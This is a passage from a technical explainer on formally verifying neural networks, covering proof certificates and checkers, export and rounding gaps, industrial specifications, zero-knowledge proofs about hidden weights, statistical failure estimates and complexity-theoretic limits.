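The two-neuron network from earlier is a complete example. Its inputs lie between −1 and 1, its output is $y = h_1 + h_2$, and the property is $y \le 2.5$. A proof that no counterexample exists must derive a contradiction from $y \ge 2.5$ in every case. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, handles equations and bounds separately. Its multipliers combine the network's equations into a single expression that must equal zero, and the checker then computes the largest value that the bounds allow for that expression.

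| Case | Expression that must equal 0 | Largest value within the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ inactive | $h_1 + h_2 - y$ | $0 + 2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | $h_1 + h_2 - y$ | $2 + 0 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | $2x_1 - y$ | $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$ |

In the last row, multiplying the equations for $z_1$, $z_2$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ by their multipliers and adding them cancels everything except $2x_1 - y$. An expression that is at most −0.5 can't be zero, so none of the three cases contains a counterexample. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover every possibility, so it checks that every split has both an active and an inactive branch. It doesn't have to choose splits or solve linear programs, as the verifier does.

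Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program, so it could have bugs and rounding errors. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. The new checker uses exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints at the root have no solution. On two sets of instances, it took on average 4.6 to 4.8 times as long as Marabou's original verification and checking.

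With this checker, a user no longer has to trust Marabou's search, but still has to trust Imandra and the step that turns the network and the property into the constraints at the root. If that step contains a mistake, the checker will confirm a proof about the wrong network. The checker's exact arithmetic also doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program. The exact value of $1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24}$ is 2, and a correct checker accepts a proof of that whatever the program outputs.

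Certificates can become enormous because they need an entry for every leaf. On one network, β-CROWN needed about 208,000 branches per property. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2026) shortens certificates by finding the facts learned during the search that the final contradiction depends on and deleting the rest. A further pass removes unnecessary dependencies. The paper's best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but verification took 7 to 20 percent longer. Users don't have to trust the shortening, because the checker would reject a shortened proof that lacked something essential.

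The developers of NeuralSAT have also published a method for generating and checking proofs. It suits their tool, which already builds a tree as it closes cases one after another. As with Marabou, users would still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but Ladner and colleagues name certificates for every "proved" answer as a long-term goal. These would catch false proofs, which now earn full points when nobody finds a counterexample.

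### The file and the program

A proof is of little use if the file that the verifier reads describes a different function from the one that runs. Developers usually write a network as a program and then export it to a file. Tracing, a common export method, runs the program once and records the operations it performs. For example, a program might double its input if the input is positive and output 10 otherwise. A trace made with the input 1 contains only the doubling. For inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier can correctly prove that the traced network never outputs more than 2, but the program outputs 10 for half of that range.

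*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists more ordinary reasons why an exported network can differ from the original: different conventions for padding the edges of an image, a wrong attention mask, the batch dimension confused with another, or versions of ONNX that define an operation differently. Such mistakes are easy to miss because the exported network still runs and gives plausible outputs. Specifications had a similar problem, because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB lacked a well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and shared parsers.

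TorchLean tries to remove the export step by letting developers write and train networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, in a style close to PyTorch. It represents each network as one graph of operations with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses that graph to run the network, compute gradients and bound outputs. Developers can interpret the graph over real numbers, single-precision numbers or intervals, so a theorem can specify which arithmetic it covers. An outside verifier can still do the hard search, but Lean checks the resulting certificate against the graph. Two of the six authors, Huan Zhang and Xiangru Zhong, also lead the α,β-CROWN team, so the two tools are more likely to work together eventually.

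Large networks need GPUs, where TorchLean calls code written in Nvidia's CUDA system. George and colleagues have not verified this code, and they explicitly mark the calls to it as boundaries of the verification. A user therefore has to trust that code, Lean's small proof-checking core and, for a network trained elsewhere, the import. This is still a lot to trust for a network on a GPU, but the assumptions are documented.

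A narrower approach is to verify only the code that issues a guarantee. Some networks come with a bound $L$ on their rate of change, and a short function certifies each output by comparing the winning label's lead with $L$, as described earlier. Existing versions of this function can be exploited. Many estimate how much each layer can stretch a difference between inputs by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a trial vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below. For a layer that doubles one input and leaves another alone, the true factor is 2, but a first step from (0.1, 1) gives about 1.01. Stopping there would roughly halve $L$ and nearly double the certified distance.

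A replacement from 2025 is written in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier, and has a machine-checked proof that its certificates are sound. The proof covers the certification function, but users still have to trust Dafny and the program that computes the scores.

### Which gaps affect every instance

Only rounding affects practically every instance, because nearly all proofs are about real numbers and nearly all networks run in floating point. The size of the errors depends on the hardware, the library, the precision and the batch size, so a proof that allows for them is valid only for the environments specified in it. For a network trained in good faith, the errors can invalidate a proof only when the property holds by a very small margin. This is not true of a network from an untrusted source, because its designer can make a rounding error change every label.

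Export errors and verifier errors depend on the software and are not inevitable. A developer who deploys the same ONNX file that the verifier read avoids most export errors, although the runtime still has to implement each operation as the verifier assumed. A bug in a verifier casts doubt on every proof that used the faulty code, so even proofs of true properties need checking again. A certificate protects a single verification result against such bugs, and it remains valid even if the verifier that produced it is found to be faulty.

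## What outside researchers need

Researchers have to obtain six things before verifying a network that another organisation built. They need some of these to run a verifier, and without the others their proof may not answer the owner's question.

| What the team needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | The team can test the network but can't bound its outputs |
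| Preprocessing steps | The proof covers a different region from the one intended |
| A specification, with units and an input domain | The verifier settles a question that nobody asked |
| Numerical settings of the deployed program | Rounding in the deployed program may invalidate a narrow proof |
| Computing time | Hard instances stay open |
| Permission to publish | Nobody else can check the result |

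Preprocessing is easy to overlook because it often happens outside the network file. For example, an image classifier's program might scale each pixel to lie between 0 and 1, subtract an average and then divide by 0.25. Suppose the owner wants a proof that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 8/255. Dividing by 0.25 turns these into changes of up to 32/255 at the network's input. A team that doesn't know about the division will allow changes of only 8/255 at the input, which correspond to 2/255 in the image. The verifier may well produce a correct proof, but it will cover only a quarter of the change that the owner asked about.

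Some preprocessing is too complicated to include in the proof. The competition's safeNLP networks take as input 30 numbers that a language model computes from a sentence. A proof covers a box around those numbers, but it doesn't show which rewordings of the sentence fall inside the box.

An input domain can also be too wide, which allows counterexamples that would not occur in practice. If a cooling controller receives the temperature of the water before and after cooling, a box around all possible readings includes cases in which the water comes out hotter than it went in. A counterexample among these cases is useless to the owner, and only someone who knows the plant can exclude such cases in advance.

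Computing time is usually the easiest item to get. The time limits for all the instances in the 2026 competition total 147.5 hours, so a team with one suitable machine could run one tool on all of them in about six days.

### Who writes the specification

Writing a useful specification takes the owner's knowledge of what the system must do and the verification team's knowledge of what a specification language can express and what a tool has a chance of proving.

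Collins Aerospace has supplied one of the few industrial examples. Its networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical part from sensor readings taken at several moments. Operators could use these estimates to replace parts when they are worn rather than on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see the estimates during a flight. A certification authority has to approve any such system for safety-critical use, and the manufacturer must show that the system has no unintended functions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the company offered the networks to the competition to bring verification researchers and the aerospace industry closer together. Collins also wrote a report with EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, titled *ForMuLA* ("formal methods use for learning assurance").

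Collins provided three convolutional networks with 400 to 800 inputs, along with robustness, monotonicity and "if-then" properties. Robustness here means that the network's estimate of remaining life changes only by a limited amount when some readings change. An "if-then" property requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the readings lie in given ranges. A verifier can check any of these properties, but only the engineers know which readings indicate wear and how many hours of life a set of readings should imply.

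These properties are much narrower than what an airline would want to know. A robustness property lets between 2 and 16 readings change by 5 to 40 percent and keeps the hundreds of others fixed, although real sensor noise would affect all of them. The robustness and monotonicity properties also apply only around particular points from the test data. The networks contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, which verifiers handle well. A second set with the company's name, in the competition's extended track, is far more demanding, with 1.2 million inputs and an average time limit of one hour.

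Another aviation example, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, needed a bigger simplification. Researchers put an image generator in front of the controller and verified the two together, which reduced the input from an image to four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. The other two, which lie between −0.8 and 0.8, represent changes in the surroundings. A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

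CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, has studied neural networks for regulating cooling towers, steering particle beams and aligning equipment in its largest collider. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how the experts involved misunderstand one another. Control engineers think in terms of stability and convergence, while verification researchers need statements in formal logic. A reasonable request such as "The temperature should stabilize around 30°C" doesn't specify how close to 30°C the temperature must stay or how soon it must get there.

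Recent standards for machine learning in safety-critical systems recommend dividing the work into three steps. A safety engineer derives a requirement from a risk analysis, a control engineer makes it concrete, for example as a temperature limit, and an expert in formal methods encodes it for a tool. According to Fink and colleagues, the three often have to repeat these steps several times. The researchers want to build tools that safety and control engineers can use directly.

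One of CERN's cooling-tower properties shows why the last step needs care. The engineers wanted to know whether the controller could ever choose a fan speed within a given range. Verifiers prove statements about every input, so the specification has to state the opposite, that the fan speed is outside the range for every input. The engineers therefore hope for a counterexample, which is a situation where the controller does choose a speed in that range. A proof means that it never will. Someone who knew only the verifier's verdict could easily report the result backwards.

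Fink and colleagues also limited their work to feed-forward networks, because networks with internal loops are much harder to verify. The physical system has a loop too, since the controller's action changes the temperature, which then becomes part of its next input. An ordinary verifier can prove that the fan runs at full speed whenever the water is above 50°C. To prove that the water never reaches 60°C, a tool also has to account for how fast the tower cools it, which requires the tower's equations in a form the tool can process. Most methods of this kind cover only a fixed number of time steps.

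The French research institute CEA-List, which develops the verifier PyRAT, argues more broadly in *Verification of neural networks* that the usual test problems are far removed from the needs of industrial users. It also objects that verifiers accept only very low-level descriptions, which leaves a wide gap between what an engineer can specify formally and what a tool can check. The Collins and CERN examples support this, because in both, people who understood the system had to reduce a question about its operation to one about a few network inputs and outputs.

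### Repeating somebody else's result

Anyone can give a question to a different verifier once it is written as an ONNX network file, a VNN-LIB specification and a time limit. VNN-LIB 2.0 has standard parsers for several programming languages, including C++, Python, Julia and OCaml, and every set in the competition's regular track now has a version in the new format. Two teams that read the same file are therefore more likely to be working on the same question.

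Ladner and colleagues have published the instances, the results and links to the submitted tools. In 2026 they also released the software that runs the competition, which runs each tool in a container, an isolated software environment that imitates the competition's cloud machines. Anyone with a suitable server can therefore repeat an evaluation. On a slower server, a tool may time out on instances that it solved in the competition, so a failure to reproduce a result is weak evidence against it.

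Owners can also use the competition to have many verifiers tried on their networks with little effort, but the networks and specifications must become public. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) invited anyone to enter a tool or propose a set of instances, without having to attend the conference. Proposals were due in early May, and results came in late July.

Software licences make the tools' results harder to repeat. The developers of the seven best-placed tools all list a commercial or closed licence. α,β-CROWN (for some instances), Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright use the commercial optimiser Gurobi, while NNV and CORA need the commercial mathematics package MATLAB. PyRAT is closed source. CEA licenses it free for academic research, so academics can rerun its proofs but can't inspect its code for errors. The highest-placed fully open-source tool, n2v, came eighth. It is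 a Python version of NNV that its developers at Vanderbilt University built to be easier for others to adopt.

Anyone can check a counterexample without an optimiser licence. Certificates could make this possible for proofs too, since checking a certificate doesn't require the optimiser that found the proof.

### Proofs about hidden weights

Many network owners will not share their weights with anyone. A zero-knowledge proof lets an owner prove a statement about the weights without revealing them.

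The owner first publishes a commitment, a piece of data computed from the weights. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the owner can't find a different set of weights that matches it. Later the owner publishes a proof that the committed weights have a certain property. Anyone can check this proof against the commitment, and if the weights lack the property, the owner has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes.

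*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) applies this to fairness. A bank, for example, would commit to its loan model before using it, then give each customer a decision, a distance $\varepsilon$ and a proof. The proof guarantees that the decision would be the same for any values of the sensitive attributes, such as race, as long as the customer's other details changed by no more than $\varepsilon$. Since every proof must match the same commitment, the bank can't secretly use a different model for some customers. The guarantee does not cover indirect discrimination, where a model treats groups differently because of other details such as where they live, if those details differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

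FairProof finds $\varepsilon$ by fixing the sensitive attributes at each possible combination of values. For each combination, it searches outward from the customer's data, through neighbouring regions in which the network is linear, until it reaches a point where the decision might change. The smallest distance over all combinations is $\varepsilon$. On a standard set of German credit data, each certificate took 1.17 minutes to produce and occupied 43.5 kilobytes. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues tried FairProof on a digit classifier with only 20 hidden neurons (*Certified but Private*, 2026). Four of five attempts ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the fifth ran out of memory at 512 gigabytes.

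Their own system, PANDA, uses the bound-propagation method CROWN instead. The two-neuron network from earlier shows what it would hide. Suppose the owner wants to prove that its output $y$ never exceeds 3. The following steps produce the proof:

1. The owner and the user agree on the input region, the claim $y \le 3$ and the architecture, which here is two inputs, two ReLUs and one output. All of this is public.
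2. The owner runs CROWN in the usual way, which gives a range of −2 to 2 for each neuron, the upper line $z/2 + 1$ and the final bound $y \le x_1 + 2$.
3. The owner commits to the weights and to all of these intermediate results, which would otherwise give away information about the weights.
4. The owner proves that each result follows from the ones before it and that the final bound is at most 3.

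Because the ReLU bends only upwards, the owner can justify the upper line in step 4 by proving that it meets the graph at both ends of the range, (−2, 0) and (2, 2). S-shaped activations such as the sigmoid bend both ways, so PANDA also checks the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line. One of these points may lie outside the neuron's range, where the line need not bound the curve. A proof that showed which points lie inside the range would leak information about it, so Zhong and colleagues found a single set of conditions that covers every case.

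The user can check all this quickly because PANDA encodes matrices as polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking a random point almost certainly exposes a false calculation.

PANDA's largest networks have three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons each and 2.9 million parameters in total. With ReLUs, producing a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core and checking it took 10 seconds, compared with 0.44 seconds to run CROWN openly. On the small network for which FairProof works, PANDA took about half as long as FairProof to produce a proof but much longer to check it, 1.2 seconds instead of 0.02.

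Like CROWN, PANDA never splits an instance into cases, so it could not prove that the two-neuron network's output stays below 2.5. On real networks, this can be a serious limitation. Zhong and colleagues tried to verify 100 properties of each of two sentence classifiers. CROWN could prove 54 for the one that assesses medical queries, but only three for the one that detects robots. PANDA is fast, but it can't give users of the robot detector much reassurance.

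### Rounding in a secret proof

Rounding is a bigger problem here than in ordinary verification. Most zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, so they have to scale and round every weight and bound. A system that keeps one decimal place and always rounds down would turn an upper limit of 0.27 into 0.2. If the network's output can reach 0.25, the system could then produce a proof that the output never exceeds 0.2. The proof would be cryptographically valid, because the owner did carry out the agreed calculation, but its conclusion would be false.

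Das, Ng and colleagues (September 2026) argue in *Azkaban* that earlier systems overlooked this gap. Azkaban uses interval arithmetic that stays valid under rounding. For example, rounding the limits outwards would turn an upper limit of 0.27 into 0.3, and the interval would still contain everything the network can output. This is hard to do efficiently inside a zero-knowledge proof, so Das and colleagues developed special methods for division and for the weighted sums that each neuron computes. They also prevent the activations from leaking information about the weights.

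Azkaban can prove fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier protocol for individual fairness, and it handles much larger networks, including convolutional ones. Das and colleagues consider Azkaban the first zero-knowledge system for certifying robustness, while Zhong and colleagues consider FairProof the first because it reduces fairness to robustness. They also report that PANDA's proofs are faster to produce than Azkaban's and substantially smaller.

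But PANDA lacks Azkaban's protection against rounding errors. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a proof their system accepts does not strictly guarantee robustness, even for the rounded version of the network. They found that PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had proved, and that its bounds differed from CROWN's by at most about 6 percent on the networks run at their standard precision. But because they tested only claims that CROWN had already proved, the experiment could detect valid proofs spoiled by rounding but not false proofs produced by it. Azkaban's proofs are slower, but they are the better choice for a safety decision.

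PANDA also needs more work before it can protect a real model. The version that Zhong and colleagues timed uses simpler protocols that do not hide the weights. They estimate that the full protocols would slow proofs by only a small constant factor.

Researchers have proved other properties of much larger networks. *FairZK* (2025) reports a proof for a model with 47 million parameters that took 343 seconds. That proof concerns an overall measure of fairness, not a guarantee for every input near a given one, so the result can't be compared with PANDA's.

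### Evidence from outputs alone

An outside researcher who can only send inputs to a network can still disprove a property by finding a counterexample. If none turns up, the researcher can estimate how often failures occur but can't prove that there are none.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose basing regulation on such estimates. A public authority would set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies, and a statistical test would decide whether a system meets it. They object that current laws require high-risk AI systems to be safe without specifying a measurable limit. They base their proposal on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours.

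The RoMA test makes random changes to an input and records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong label. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and, if not, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label's confidence would cross a chosen threshold. gRoMA extends the test by repeating it for many randomly chosen inputs of one class and averaging the results. About 18,400 inputs are enough to bring that average within one percentage point of its true value with 95 percent confidence, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound.

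The fitted curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to observe. Without it, showing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one input in a billion fails would take about three billion random inputs with no failures. A much smaller sample can produce an equally low estimate when the curve is used, but that estimate depends on the curve being accurate far beyond the observed scores. A hidden backdoor triggered by a few rare inputs would not show up in an ordinary sample. RoMA is meant for random faults, and Levy and Perl do not claim that it covers deliberate attacks.

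In a test on the aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates differed from exactly computed failure rates by less than 1 percent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and timed out on slightly larger networks. The test supports using RoMA where failures are fairly common, but it gives little evidence about failure rates of one in a billion, where the bell curve matters most.

Levy and Perl prefer statistics to formal proof for two reasons. The first is that proof becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. This is true of the hardest cases, but verifiers find proofs for many larger networks in the 2026 competition. The second is that owners will not give outsiders the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs let owners of small and medium-sized networks prove results without revealing the weights, but the owner has to cooperate and do most of the computing. If the model is very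 large or the owner refuses to cooperate, outsiders may have to rely on statistics. The statistical method RoMA needs the network's confidence scores, which a service that returns only a label does not provide.

| What the outsider receives | What the outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | A proof or a counterexample for any property the outsider chooses, if a verifier can settle it |
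| Architecture, a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof | The particular claim that the owner has proved, if the proof allows for rounding |
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Counterexamples, and an estimate of how often failures occur |

### Whether to share the weights

Developers have commercial reasons to keep weights secret, since training can be expensive and competitors could copy the result. Secrecy also helps security and privacy, because attackers who have the weights can design more effective attacks and may be able to recover information about the training data. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose model was trained on patients' records. Publishing its weights could expose those records and break US health-privacy law.

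The main argument for sharing the weights is that outsiders can then choose what to check. An owner who keeps them secret can publish only the favourable certificates. Zhong and colleagues recognise this risk, and add that secrecy can prevent other kinds of inspection that a robustness certificate doesn't replace. For example, certificates for the ten standard aircraft properties would not have revealed the disagreements with the tables that Boniol and colleagues found. With the weights, a team can also use stronger verifiers than PANDA.

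An owner can also give the weights to a regulator or a hired auditor in confidence. This allows a full investigation with less risk of a leak, but everyone else has to trust the auditor's report. A zero-knowledge proof could let the public check some findings, provided the auditor chooses the properties and confirms the committed weights are the ones in use.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for models that contain personal data or were very expensive to train. Small control networks often don't contain such data and weren't expensive to train. Collins published its remaining-life networks, and in 2026, four years after they first entered the competition, researchers were still testing new verifiers on them at no cost to the company.

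## Limits that hold for every verifier

A team with the network's weights, a clear specification and plenty of computing time may still get no answer from a verifier. A better verifier would often help, but complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, shows that part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem and remains for every verifier.

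### A logic formula as a network

The usual starting point is 3-SAT, whose input is a formula of true-or-false variables grouped into clauses of three. For example, the clause "A or not B or C" holds if A is true, B is false or C is true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold.

Anyone can check a proposed assignment quickly, so 3-SAT belongs to the class of problems called NP. Finding an assignment seems much harder, since $v$ variables allow $2^v$ of them. Every problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time, meaning time below some fixed power of the input's length. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also solve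 3-SAT in polynomial time.

To show that verification is NP-hard, one turns an arbitrary formula into a verification instance. The network gets one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes one ReLU neuron. For "A or not B or C" the neuron computes

$$\max(1 - a - (1 - b) - c,\ 0) = \max(b - a - c,\ 0).$$

Only one of the eight possible assignments violates this clause: A false, B true and C false. The neuron outputs 1 for that assignment and 0 for the other seven. The network's first output adds up the clause neurons' outputs, so it counts the violated clauses.

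The inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, which would break the construction. If every input is 1/2, each clause neuron receives $1 - 3/2$ and outputs 0, even if the formula has no solution. Each variable $a$ therefore needs two more neurons, $\max(a - \tfrac12, 0)$ and $\max(\tfrac12 - a, 0)$, which add up to $|a - \tfrac12|$. This is the toy network for $|x|$, shifted by half a unit. The sum reaches 1/2 only if $a$ is 0 or 1. The second output adds these neurons for all $v$ variables, so it reaches $v/2$ only if the inputs form a true-or-false assignment.

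Each SAT ReLU network in the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe encodes a 3-SAT formula. For a formula with $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network has $v$ inputs, $c + 2v$ hidden neurons and two outputs. The property to prove is that no input gives 0 on the first output and $v/2$ on the second. A counterexample is a solution of the formula, and a proof shows that the formula has none. Such a network can be written down very quickly, so a verifier that settled every instance in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

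Katz and colleagues put forward the result in their Reluplex paper, but their proof had flaws, which Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, explain and repair. The neurons that should have kept each input close to 0 or 1 in fact let through everything in between. (A follow-up paper by Katz and colleagues also repaired this.)

Sälzer and Lange then looked for the simplest networks that are still hard to verify. One hidden layer and a single output are enough, because the network can subtract one of the two sums above from the other. Deeper networks are hard to verify even when every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed positive number or a fixed negative number, so storing weights with very few digits does not make verification easy.

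Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification stays hard however small the input region is, as long as it contains a ball of any size. The reason can be seen in networks without biases, where halving all the inputs halves the output, so the network's behaviour very close to zero is a scaled-down copy of its behaviour everywhere else.

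Sälzer and Lange proved that a violated property always has a counterexample with reasonably few digits. No similar result is known for proofs that a property holds. If every true property had a short certificate of some kind, so would every logical formula without a solution, and NP would equal coNP, which most researchers also doubt. A better format could shorten many of Marabou's long certificates, but probably not all.

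If P ≠ NP, no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every instance, because neural network verification is NP-hard.

### Networks with few inputs

The network built from a formula needs an input for every variable. The aircraft networks have only five inputs, so they might belong to an easier class.

Verification is easier when a network has few inputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions in which it is linear, and a verifier can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. With $d$ inputs and $H$ hidden layers of $n$ neurons, there are at most about $n^{Hd}$ regions. This bound is polynomial in $n$ if $H$ and $d$ stay fixed while the layers get wider, but it can still be enormous. For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, it is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$.

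A better method would keep $d$ out of the exponent of $N$, the length of the instance. Its running time would be $F(d) \cdot N^c$, where $c$ is a constant and $F$ may grow arbitrarily fast. For five inputs, $F(5)$ is a constant factor. Problems that have such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification has no such method, even with one hidden layer, unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal. The belief that they differ is much like the belief that P ≠ NP. It concerns the Clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains $k$ nodes that are all linked to one another. Trying every set of $k$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes takes about $n^k$ steps, and FPT ≠ W[1] means that no method can remove $k$ from the exponent.

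The proof turns a graph into a network with only $k$ inputs. The graph's nodes have $k$ colours, and the clique must contain one node of each colour. Each input selects a node of one colour by its number. The network detects a link from the sum of the two nodes' numbers, which come from a set such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, where no two pairs have the same sum. The network's largest output is $k + k(k-1)/2$ if the clique exists and at least 1 less if it doesn't. With three colours, the largest output is 6 with a clique and at most 5 without one, so a verifier that can prove an upper bound of 5 has shown that there is no clique.

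If the depth can grow, verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single input. One input can be enough because each added layer can double the number of straight pieces in the network's function. For inputs from 0 to 1, the two-neuron function $2\max(x, 0) - 4\max(x - \tfrac12, 0)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it ten times gives 1,024 straight pieces, and applying it $v$ times gives $2^v$, as many as there are assignments of $v$ true-or-false variables.

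### Injectivity and steepness

A small number of inputs helps more when verifying some structural properties, such as injectivity, which requires different inputs to give different outputs. The hidden layer of the $|x|$ network is injective, because $\max(x, 0)$ and $\max(-x, 0)$ together determine the size and sign of $x$. The whole network is not injective, because it gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$.

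A layer with $d$ inputs is injective if every region has $d$ active neurons with independent weights, because the input can be worked out from those neurons. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved that deciding whether one layer is injective is coNP-complete, so it is as hard as proving that a formula has no solution. They also found a fixed-parameter method, which searches for a region with too few independent active neurons by building up the set of active neurons one at a time. By Helly's theorem, a result in geometry, the method tries at most $d + 1$ candidates at each step, and it needs at most $d$ steps. For five inputs, that is about $6^5 = 7{,}776$ cases, however wide the layer is. Listing the regions of a layer with 50 neurons could take around $50^5$, or 312 million, cases.

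This advantage disappears with two or more hidden layers. Froese and colleagues showed in the later paper that injectivity then has no fixed-parameter method either, under the same kind of assumption as before.

The Lipschitz constant, the smallest valid bound on a network's rate of change, is harder still to compute. Finding it exactly is NP-hard with one hidden layer, and no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm exists unless FPT = W[1]. With two hidden layers, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate within a constant factor of the true value, even a factor of a thousand, for every network. A program can always get a valid bound by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, but that bound comes with no such guarantee. For networks whose output is a convex function of the input, Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds the exact constant when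 distance is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs.

### The refuted hypothesis

NP-hardness rules out polynomial time but doesn't determine how slow the best method has to be. To bound this time, researchers relied on a stronger assumption from 1999, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables in time $2^{\varepsilon n}$.

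In October 2026 this turned out to be false. OpenAI released a faster algorithm on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which followed a day later, presents another, found by an internal Claude model, with a proof formalised in Lean. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the algorithms take time

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

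The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than $n$. If we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$, it is about $0.66n$ for $2^{100}$ variables and $0.13n$ for $2^{10{,}000}$. The resulting bound still grows faster than any polynomial. Verification is still NP-hard, and P versus NP remains open.

The algorithms also have no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's faster version tries every assignment unless the formula has at least $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and estimated when it would become faster than the best older methods. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, that happens at about $2^{420}$ clauses, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general formulas, Majdoddin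 found that no algorithm built in the same way can be faster than the older methods below about $2^{6{,}000}$ variables.

The status of some theorems about verification did change. The September 2026 version of the later paper by Froese and colleagues shows, assuming ETH, that listing all the regions is essentially the best possible method. The table separates results that assume ETH from those with other assumptions.

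| Result | Assumption | Status since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier settles every instance in polynomial time | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Some true properties have no short certificate | NP ≠ coNP | Unchanged |
| The exponent of the running time must grow with the number of inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Unchanged |
| The exponent must grow in proportion to the number of inputs | ETH | No longer supported |
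| Deciding whether a layer is injective takes time exponential in its size | ETH | A slightly weaker version survives under an older hypothesis |

The third and fourth rows rule out different methods. A method whose exponent grows like $\sqrt{d}$ is compatible with FPT ≠ W[1] but not with ETH. Since ETH is unproven, such a method might still exist.

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only running times such as $2^{L^{0.99}}$ for formulas of length $L$. The new algorithms are slower than that. Many old bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents if the reduction from 3-SAT doesn't enlarge the problem much. The reduction for injectivity enlarges it only by a constant factor, so for a layer with $m$ neurons and $d$ inputs, the hypothesis still rules out running times such as $2^{(m+d)^{0.99}}$.

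The bound on the number of inputs is harder to restore, because it relies on the bound for Clique, which depends on a logarithmic factor that the Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to detect. Szeider has suggested a new assumption about finding a clique in a $k \times k$ grid of nodes, which would restore the old bound for Clique and, with it, the bound on verification with one hidden layer (Molter 2026, *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]*). But this assumption is only weeks old, so few people can have tried to refute it. FPT ≠ W[1] is much older, though it has also lost some support, since it used to follow from ETH.

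If a theorem's assumption fails, its conclusion may still be true or may turn out to be false. It was false for Cluster Editing, the problem of turning a graph into separate cliques by changing at most $k$ links. ETH implied that every algorithm for this problem needs time exponential in $k$, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) presents one that doesn't. This took a new argument, because a faster method for 3-SAT speeds up another problem only if that problem can be written as a formula of nearly the same size. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives examples where the obvious formula is too long, such as problems whose solution must be a connected part of a graph.

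Verification probably has the same obstacle. Choosing which ReLUs are active takes only one true-or-false variable per neuron, but the formula would also have to express the arithmetic on the weights, which takes many more variables. On current evidence, the new algorithms don't give a faster verifier even in theory.

### Inputs of unlimited size

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. If their weights are rational numbers and linear inequalities describe the region and the condition, verification is decidable, meaning that a complete verifier always finishes, because it has only finitely many cases to check. Verification can be undecidable for models that accept inputs of any size.

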